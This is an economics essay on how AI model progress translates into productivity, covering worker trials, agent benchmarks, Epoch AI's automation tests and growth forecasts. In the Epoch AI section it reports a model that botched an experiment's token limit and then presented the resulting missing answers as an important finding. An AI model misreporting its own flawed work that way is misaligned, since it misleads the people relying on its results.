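A model trained with ten times the compute cut the time per task by 12.3%, or about 9% when calculated using the logarithm of time. It also raised grades by a quarter of a point (0.18 standard deviations) and earnings per minute by 16.1%. Translators who had been slower than the median on the unaided text saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in compute. The faster half saved 4.9%, which is small enough to be chance.

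These results are dated, since the largest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. The 13 models also covered little more than a hundredfold range of training compute. Translation is among the occupations most exposed to AI, so other professions might gain less.

### Consultants, analysts and managers

A year later, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) repeated the design with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, using models from Meta's Llama 2 to GPT-5. Nearly half the participants had at least five years of experience, and the screening survey had rejected about 90% of applicants. In one task, a manager had to use two long International Monetary Fund documents to correct a junior analyst's unreliable report on investing in Greece, and write the analyst a tactful email. Tasks took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 per task, or $30 if an expert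 rated the result at least 5 out of 7.

Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. The published standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 15%.

The 8% also includes part of the benefit of having AI at all, not just the benefit of a newer model, because Merali counted people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. That can matter a lot. The same method shows grades on analytical tasks rising by 0.38 points for each year of progress, yet among people who all had AI, larger models did not raise grades.

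Merali attributes 56% of the yearly time saving to more training compute and the rest to better methods. This split is little more than a guess. It relies on an estimate that a tenfold increase in compute cuts task time by about 6%. An effect that large would turn up nearly a third of the time even if compute made no difference. Larger models also tend to be newer, so some of the benefit credited to compute may come from better methods.

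| | Translation (2024) | Consulting, data analysis and management (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a task | 10 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time saved with ten times the compute | 12.3% | About 6%, not statistically significant |
| Change in grade with ten times the compute | +0.25 points out of 7 | None detected |

AI helped less with work that needed other tools, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. It raised total earnings by $0.34 a minute on these tasks and by $1.58 on purely analytical ones. Yearly progress also looked slower on these tasks, at 4.8% compared with 10.7%, but the difference nearly disappears (9.6% and 10.5%) after adjusting for participants' backgrounds. Participants could only exchange text with the models, so the experiment could not test today's agents, which can open the spreadsheet and send the email themselves.

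The study's estimate of how much people gain from having AI at all should be treated with caution, because the gain in speed was far smaller than the gain in earnings. People with AI earned 81% more per minute before bonuses ($1.24 compared with $0.69), and Merali bases a projection for the US economy on this gain. People without AI took about 27 minutes on average, and people with AI took 1.7 minutes less, or 2.4 minutes less after adjusting for the task. Either difference could be due to chance.

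Averaging earnings per minute gives very fast submissions a lot of weight, which probably explains most of the gap. At $15 a task, two people who finish in 5 and 45 minutes earn an average of $1.67 a minute. Two people who each take 25 minutes earn an average of $0.60 a minute, even though the average time is the same.

### People who made good answers worse

Merali also had experts grade the work that models produced on the analytical tasks without human help. These grades rose by about half a point with every tenfold increase in compute, and the strongest models scored 5 to 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 working alone and about 4.35 working with AI, whichever model they used.

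So participants improved the drafts of weak models but made those of strong models worse. Someone with one of the best models could often have doubled their pay by submitting its answer unchanged. The experiment doesn't show why participants didn't do this. They may have asked for help with only parts of the task, or replaced good passages with their own because they couldn't tell which were better.

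The finding that assisted grades stayed flat on average is uncertain. The 95% interval includes a rise of up to 0.27 points for each tenfold increase in compute, half the rate at which the models' own grades rose. Translators also produced better work with stronger models. But if the flat pattern holds for other short analytical tasks, companies that require a person to rewrite every draft will miss most of the improvement in quality.

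### 34% less time or a horizon 380 times as long

If task time falls by 8% a year, it will be 34% lower after five years (1 − 0.92^5). Over the same period, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold (2^(60/7)). On these figures, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to only about 5% less time on an assisted task.

Both trends can be real because Merali measured how long people take to finish tasks of a fixed length, while the horizon measures how long a task the model can do alone. Once a model can do a 26-minute task, being able to do a week-long one saves little or no additional time on the short task. The person still has to read the instructions, tell the model what to do and judge the answer. If that takes 14 of the 26 minutes, even an instant and perfect model can save only 46% of the time.

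A longer horizon saves time on longer jobs. Suppose someone gives a model a job that would take them 40 hours, and spends three hours describing it and checking the result. That saves 37 hours, as much as cutting the time spent on about 250 of the short tasks by 34%. Merali's tasks took between 20 minutes and an hour, so this kind of gain could not appear in the results.

### Programmers who would not work without AI

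Software developers were among the first to hand over longer jobs to AI, which has made its effect on them hard to measure. In its trials, METR had experienced developers list tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%).

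METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time taken by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. It cut the time by 4% for the 47 new developers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The change among the returning developers since the first trial is striking, but both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

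METR believes the second trial understates the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially after METR lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would have taken 20 hours without it.

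Leaving out such tasks can hide most of the gain. A developer might have ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves 4% of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. If the developer submits only the short tasks, the trial would show a 4% saving. Over all eleven tasks, the time falls from 40 hours to 21.2, a saving of 47%.

A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), also finds a speed-up. It estimates 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These estimates still cover only the tasks that developers were willing to submit.

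Some developers also ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so the time spent on any one task was no longer a meaningful measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

Estimates based on records of ordinary work are much higher. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 sessions in which seven METR staff used the agent Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. These estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the time the staff actually spent, depending on the person. The analysis treats this range as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because people give agents the work that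 agents do well, including jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, concludes from the eightfold rise in daily merged code reported by Anthropic that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, although others at METR disagree. One way to reach this result is to make the textbook assumption that researchers keep spending a fixed share a of their time on coding, and that code and other work can partly replace each other. Eight times the code then raises output by a factor of 8^a, which is 2 if coding takes a third of their time and 2.8 if it takes half. The argument also depends on each line of code being as useful and concise as it was before 2025. This is its weakest point, because agents make long code very easy to write.

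The estimates are higher when people have more freedom to choose which tasks they give to AI. They are lowest in trials that randomly assign AI to tasks and highest for tasks that people chose to give to an agent. A trial can therefore find a small average effect even among people who benefit greatly from AI.

### Freelance projects and office work

Other tests have the model work alone and compare its finished work with a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. An agent succeeds at a project only if reviewers consider its result at least as good as the professional's.

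When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of projects. About 46% of the failures were below professional standard, and 36% were incomplete or malformed. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The success rate had risen 16.5-fold in about a year, while the failure rate had fallen only from 97.5% to 58.7%, a factor of 1.7.

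This is the strongest sign so far that models are starting to replace paid work and not only assist with it. Clients paid for these projects, and partial success counts as failure. But if a client gave every project to Claude Fable 5.2, more than half of the results would still be inadequate, and the client would have to inspect each one to find out which.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers more ordinary office work. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience. By October 2025 the best models were approaching the experts' quality, and scores had been rising roughly linearly.

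OpenAI has since written a harder internal version with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra while generating 22% fewer tokens, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The importance of that gain is hard to judge without the starting score.

A benchmark's scoring rule also determines whether it is a better measure of useful drafts or of finished work. Agents' Last Exam, on which GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at about a twentieth of the cost per task, has a measure that gives partial credit. On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, a single invented citation reduces the score to zero, just as it might make the work worthless in a real law firm. GPT-6.2 Astra passed these assignments more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. On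 questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts. For someone who wants to stop checking the model's work, that figure is more useful than its average accuracy.

Strict scoring can't make up for tasks that are unlike a job. In a February 2026 report listed by Longterm Wiki, Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued that the tasks in benchmarks of economic value are too self-contained to indicate full automation. An employee has to find out what the client really wants and which of last month's files is the right one, but a benchmark usually supplies both.

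### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho gave the best agents of early 2026 tasks from his own work week. The agents failed every task, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade.

In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to more of Epoch AI's work, including graphic design and planning research. The researchers graded the models against the same requirements they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

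Some of the failures would have been easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but still drew a chart too crowded to read comfortably. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clear, than at work that called for judgement.

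By November newer models were available, but none of the six tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on the ECI. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

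Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the share of unmet requirements fell from 35% to 18%, while the number of finished tasks stayed at zero. Both can happen because a task is finished only when every requirement is met. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% it would meet all ten 14% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. The models did worse than these figures, probably because they meet the easy requirements and repeatedly miss the same hard ones.

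The test is small and comes from one organisation, which mostly researches and writes about AI. It may also slightly understate models' abilities, because Epoch AI removed a basic charting task that Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first attempt. Staff now partly automate that task in their daily work.

### Does value jump when AI can finish the job?

Hong and colleagues think other work will follow the same pattern as the charting task. When a result meets 65% of the requirements, a person still has to find and fix every mistake, but once models can meet all the requirements, people hand the task over to them. On this view, better models can appear to add little to productivity for years and then suddenly add a lot.

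A simple example shows when that would happen. Suppose a job takes ten hours alone and 6.6 hours with AI's help, a saving of 34%. The worker can instead hand it over, spending an hour in total on describing the job and checking the result. If the result isn't good enough, the worker throws it away and does the job in 6.6 hours as before. If the AI succeeds with probability s, the average time in hours is:

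1 + 6.6 × (1 − s)

Handing over the job saves time only if the success rate, s, is above 15% (1/6.6). The table uses the three success rates from the Remote Labor Index and two higher ones, and assumes the worker always picks the faster option.

| AI's success rate | Average hours if the worker hands over the job | Output per hour compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7.4 | 1.5-fold (helping is faster) |
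| 21% | 6.2 | 1.6-fold |
| 41.3% | 4.9 | 2.1-fold |
| 80% | 2.3 | 4.3-fold |
| 95% | 1.3 | 7.5-fold |

Improvement below a 15% success rate doesn't help this worker. Above 15%, every ten percentage points save 40 minutes, so output per hour rises gradually at first rather than jumping. It then grows faster and faster, because 40 minutes is a much larger share of a two-hour job than of a six-hour one. Raising the success rate from 2.5% to 21%, more than an eightfold increase, increases output by about 6%, while raising it from 80% to 95% increases output by about 75%.

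Productivity does jump suddenly if the worker stops checking. At a 99% success rate, almost all the remaining time is the hour spent describing the job and checking the result. If checking takes 45 minutes of that hour, skipping it makes the worker about four times as productive, but one job in a hundred will be faulty and go uncaught.

Productivity rises more smoothly as models improve if their failed work is still useful. Suppose a failed attempt halves the remaining work, from 6.6 hours to 3.3. Then handing over the job takes 4.3 hours even if the AI never fully succeeds, which is faster than working with its help. Some of the failed work at Epoch AI was useful in this way, such as a crowded chart that a designer could simplify. The experiment with the wrong token limit was not worth keeping, because someone would have had to notice the mistake and run it again.

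Jobs also consist of many tasks, and models won't become good enough to take over all of them at the same time. If making basic charts takes 5% of a researcher's 40-hour week, handing all of that work to a model frees at most two hours.

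## When would better models change the whole economy?

Better models would change the whole economy if they took over a large share of its work. Getting several times better at work they already do would matter much less, because making cheap work even cheaper saves very little. Published estimates of how much AI will add to US productivity over ten years range from under 1% to about 20%, but the highest comes from counting a productivity gain as a cost saving, and correcting this lowers it to about 7%. By late 2026, AI had clearly raised investment and share prices, but productivity growth was still within its historical range.

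### Three tests

The most direct sign of a game changer is that machines take over a kind of work from people. We can detect this by comparing an occupation's employment with its output. If a country produces as many translations as before with half as many translators, machines have probably taken over much of the work. If output falls along with employment, customers may want fewer translations.

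Another sign would be spending on AI comparable to the wages it replaces. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts US spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, which implies an economy of roughly $34 trillion. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, so if AI did a tenth of their work at half the price, buyers would pay more than $1 trillion a year for it. In November 2026 the economist Jared Bernstein put the AI industry's revenue at just under $300 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs*.

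However, revenue can understate how much AI changes the economy, because competition may push the price of AI far below the wages it replaces. In *Bubbel Trubbel*, a conversation published by Krugman (2026), Furman pointed out that a customer who finds Claude too expensive can easily move to ChatGPT.

The broadest test is whether growth in labour productivity, or output per hour of work, rises above its historical range. US labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year after that, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). A single good quarter would be weak evidence, but growth of more than 3% a year for at least five years would be well above both averages.

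AI can transform an occupation long before it affects national economic figures. If free machines did all the work of an occupation that earns 0.5% of all wages, the economy would save only about 0.3% of its costs.

### The share of work times the saving

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu turned this reasoning into a forecast. By his rule, which builds on a result called Hulten's theorem, the gain in productivity equals the affected tasks' share of the economy times the average cost saving on those tasks. With the inputs he used, the calculation is:

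exposed tasks × share worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs

= 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7%

An earlier study estimated that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks. Acemoglu assumed that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of these within ten years. The 27% saving is an average from early experiments with call-centre workers and writers. He included the last number because exposed tasks also use equipment, which AI does not make cheaper.

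A gain of 0.7% over ten years is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because most of the evidence on savings came from tasks that are fairly easy for AI. Nobody could find such a small effect in the official data, where a single revision can be about ten times as large. In November 2026, for example, US statisticians revised one quarter's annualised productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.1%.

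In a 2024 reply to Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and used different inputs to estimate a much higher gain of 0.7 percentage points a year (summarised in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, 2026). *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects more to the forecast leaving out AI's effect on research. It argues that if more fields could make discoveries with large amounts of computing power, that alone could double productivity growth.

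### How the same rule gives 20%

Merali's experiment with consultants, analysts and managers found that each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. Merali uses the same rule to project a 20% gain over ten years. Merali keeps the exposed share and labour's share of costs the same but drops the 23% filter, arguing that running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wages, and replaces the 27% saving with a productivity gain of 175%. Dropping the filter multiplies the result by 4.3, and the larger gain multiplies it by another 6.5.

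To get the 175%, Merali starts with the finding that people with AI earned 81% more per minute, then adds five more years of progress at 8% a year to represent the middle of the decade (1.813 / 0.92^5 = 2.75, or 175% more than without AI).

But a 175% rise in productivity cuts costs by 64%, not 175%, because someone who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36% of the time for the same work. With a 64% saving, the rule gives a gain of 7%. The gain could be somewhat larger if companies responded to lower costs by having more of this work done. If they kept spending the same share of their budgets on it, output would rise by about 12%, still well below 20%.

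The 81% starting point is doubtful too, because people using AI saved only about 2.4 minutes on a 27-minute task. The table shows how much the result depends on these choices.

| Calculation | Gain on each task | Share of exposed tasks worth automating | Gain for the economy over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 27% | 23% | 0.7% |
| Acemoglu's saving without the filter | 27% | 100% | 3.1% |
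| Merali | 175% | 100% | 19.9% |
| The same gain converted to a cost saving | 64% | 100% | 7.2% |
| Actual time saved, plus five years of progress | 40% | 100% | 4.5% |
| The same with Acemoglu's filter | 40% | 23% | 1.0% |

A 7% gain over ten years would raise annual productivity growth by about 0.7 percentage points, from 1.6% to 2.3%. That would be very valuable, but it would only return growth to its 1947–2007 average. A 20% gain would raise growth to about 3.4%, above the historical range.

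Even if AI did all the exposed work for free, the economy would save only 11% of its costs (0.199 × 0.57). Models many times better would raise that limit only if they could do more kinds of work, so the exposed share, 19.9%, is the most important number. It is also the most likely to be out of date, because it comes from a 2023 study, before agents could carry out long jobs alone.

### Weak links

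Hulten's theorem works well for small improvements, but the effect of a very large improvement depends on how easily the economy can replace one kind of work with another.

Suppose caring for a patient takes one hour of paperwork and one hour of nursing. AI makes the paperwork ten times as fast, and the staff this frees become nurses. Each patient now takes 1.1 hours instead of 2, so the hospital can treat 1.8 times as many. If AI makes the paperwork ten times as fast again, each patient takes 1.01 hours, and the hospital can treat only 9% more patients. Nursing, which used to take half the staff's time, now takes 99% of it. This is the bottleneck formula applied to a workplace, and economists call work like nursing a weak link.

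Across an economy, spending shifts in the same way towards whatever AI does badly. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, adds that similar shifts have happened throughout American history. Much of GDP already comes from government and subsidised sectors that are slow to change, and he doubts that they will adopt AI quickly or use it well.

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI could do some tasks in unlimited amounts:

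new GDP / old GDP = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is those tasks' current share of GDP. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch to a task when it becomes cheaper. If σ is 0.3 and a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, buyers use only about 3% more of it, so they spend less on it in total. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their main calculations.

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only 2%, and if σ is 0.3, by less than 1%. Half of all paid labour amounts to a third of GDP, and automating it would raise GDP by about 19% with σ at 0.3 (the paper gives 18%).

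These results hold the amount of other work constant, as if the people whose tasks AI took over stopped working. The last column of the table shows what the same formula implies if they and their equipment all moved to the remaining tasks, and they did those tasks as well as the people already doing them. In reality, some programmers would retrain as nurses or electricians and many would not, so the true gain would be between the two.

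| Share of GDP that AI does in unlimited amounts | GDP multiplied by, if σ is 0.3 | If σ is 0.5 | If σ is 0.3 and everyone moves to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 72 |

Weak links therefore make the gains much smaller than "unlimited" suggests, but they don't rule out a game changer. If AI took over the work behind a third of GDP within ten years, even the 19% gain would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, enough to lift it out of its historical range. The same change spread over 40 years would add less than half a point a year.

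History gives the argument some support, because past growth came mostly from machines taking on more kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) would have grown 87% less by 2023, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. The estimate is rough because the economists asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated in each period. It also falls to 57% if σ is 0.1.

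### What would make growth keep accelerating?

Some economists and AI researchers expect economic growth itself to speed up, which would bring far more than a one-off gain. In their models, this happens because machines that can do all the work can also build more machines and invent better ones.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, $100 of capital goes with $40 of output a year, a fifth of output pays for new capital, and 5% of the old capital wears out each year. If machines needed no workers, the output from $100 of machines would pay for $8 of new ones a year while $5 of the old ones wore out, so the stock would grow by 3% a year. If inventions doubled the output of each machine, the stock would grow by 11% a year, and if they doubled it again, by 27%. Today growth can't speed up like this, because new machines need people to work with them, and the number of people grows slowly.

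The loop requires machines to do practically everything, including research and physical work. If people still have to do 5% of tasks, growth in this model eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. They think people will probably still do some jobs for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Better language models alone would not do any of these jobs. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) finds weak links in research too, since a computer can invert a matrix instantly but people still decide which matrix to invert.

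When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at today's steady growth. In their fastest scenario, machines across the whole economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and growth becomes explosive around 2060. But that scenario starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice what the United States has had, so the real economy is already behind it.

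Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even this scenario, in which growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, is too slow. The essay predicts at least 30%, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to assume. At 30% a year, an economy doubles about every two years and eight months.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, identifies several features of the model that could make it too pessimistic:

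- New ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks together, but companies have a strong reason to aim their research at whatever is holding them back.
- AI can't speed up its own development separately from the rest of the economy.
- The only workers are people, although AI agents in software already resemble workers whose numbers can grow as fast as investment allows.

The point about directed research is the most serious, because weak links increase the reward for automating them. When nursing takes up 99% of a hospital's labour, anyone who can automate part of it stands to earn a great deal. Digital workers help less than they seem to, because their numbers can grow only in tasks AI can do. Coey has not built a model with these changes and concedes that proposing them is much easier than building one. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model in which growth can explode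 despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

So the two sides disagree mainly about how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, and much less about what would happen if it did. A time horizon measured on software tasks is very weak evidence of how quickly that will happen, because those tests leave out most of the tasks that would hold growth back.

### How fast can companies reorganise?

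A model that can do a job affects the economy only once companies use it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that adoption will take decades. By "GPT" he means a general-purpose technology, such as steam power, electricity or the personal computer. To benefit from these, companies had to reorganise their work and invest in much more than the technology itself. He also notes that earlier booms in automation enthusiasm ended with stock-market peaks around 1929, 1973 and 2000.

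Factory electrification is the standard example. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart (2026) describes factories built around a large central engine, with belts carrying power to every machine. Replacing the engine with an electric motor achieved little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, which required new factories and new habits.

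Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask which kind of invention AI resembles:

- The light bulb made workers more productive as it spread, but once every workplace had one, the extra growth ended.
- The dynamo, which generates electricity, kept improving and led to a long series of other inventions, so its effect on growth lasted.
- The microscope made research itself more productive.

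Suppose AI makes the economy 5% more productive and takes ten years to spread. If AI is like the light bulb, annual growth is half a percentage point higher for those ten years and then returns to normal. If it is like the dynamo, better models and new uses for them add another 5% in every later decade, and growth stays half a point higher. Models that get several times better with each generation would therefore help make AI a dynamo, provided that the improvements reach new kinds of work.

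Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. The theorems AI agents proved in 2026 strengthen the comparison with the microscope. But Baily and colleagues add that today's growth rate still includes the fading benefits of earlier information technology, so AI must replace those benefits before it can raise growth.

One reply to Hanson is that AI will spread faster because anyone with an internet connection can use it in ordinary language. He answers that adding economic value takes much more than that, and that many companies have found it hard. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that AI can do much of the reorganising itself. Someone, apparently Hanson, responded that AI was not remotely capable of this and would not be soon.

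Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. Moving a company to new software is often one of the slowest parts of a reorganisation, and AI agents can now rewrite a large program within weeks. But a reorganisation also involves deciding who should do what and persuading people to accept it, which takes the kind of judgement models lacked in Epoch AI's tests. AI will probably speed up the technical work well before it speeds up the rest.

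American companies are still early in adopting AI. About 18% had adopted it by the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026). A survey of executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that adoption was widespread but shallow. The executives believed AI had already made their companies more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they thought. Most of the gains seemed to come from new products and higher demand, with less from cutting costs.

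### A boom in building, not yet in productivity

The AI boom has made the US economy larger, but mostly because companies and shareholders are spending more. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how different the economy would be without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About three-quarters of that paid for imports, which don't add to American output, so this spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices also led people to spend more, and the two effects together raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

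These gains would exist even if nobody got any useful work done with AI, and they could reverse. Furman estimates that if the buildout ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. He stresses that the estimate comes from one model. He also believes that AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

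Official figures fit that description. Output per hour rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It rose 2.1% over the full year, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is slightly below the average for 1947 to 2007.

Growth has nevertheless improved, from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 to 2.2% a year since. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (February 2026) reported the most optimistic explanation, which is that productivity follows a J-curve. Companies first spend time and money learning to use a new technology, then enter a "harvest phase" when the benefits appear. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas also saw the first signs of AI's effect after a large upward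 revision of the data in March.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) argue instead that something other than AI probably explains the improvement, since most of it came before companies used generative AI much. Their explanation fits the timing better. AI may still have contributed a little in 2026, but growth of 2.1% over the latest year shows no sign of a sharp acceleration.

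Employment data show little sign so far that machines are taking over people's work on a large scale. The best early evidence came from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024 and linked their answers to official pay records. Users of AI chatbots saved about 3% of their working time on average, but the economists found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out all but very small effects. However, the study covered chatbots that answered questions, not agents that complete long jobs.

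More capable models have changed the economy only slightly. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found that AI had small and mixed effects on American jobs, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. The Tribune reports that in September layoffs were little changed at 1.6 million and job openings rose to 7.5 million.

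Workers' share of output fell to 53% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Replacing people with machines would lower that share, but Jones and Tonetti's figures show that capital's share had already risen from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, mostly before generative AI existed.

Employment may also change less smoothly than the models improve. IBTimes UK reports that Furman told Krugman and Bernstein he is most afraid of a recession in which companies lay people off and, because of AI, never hire them back. Companies that could already do without some staff may put off cutting them while business is good. If so, companies could suddenly shift work to AI in the next downturn, years after models became able to do it.
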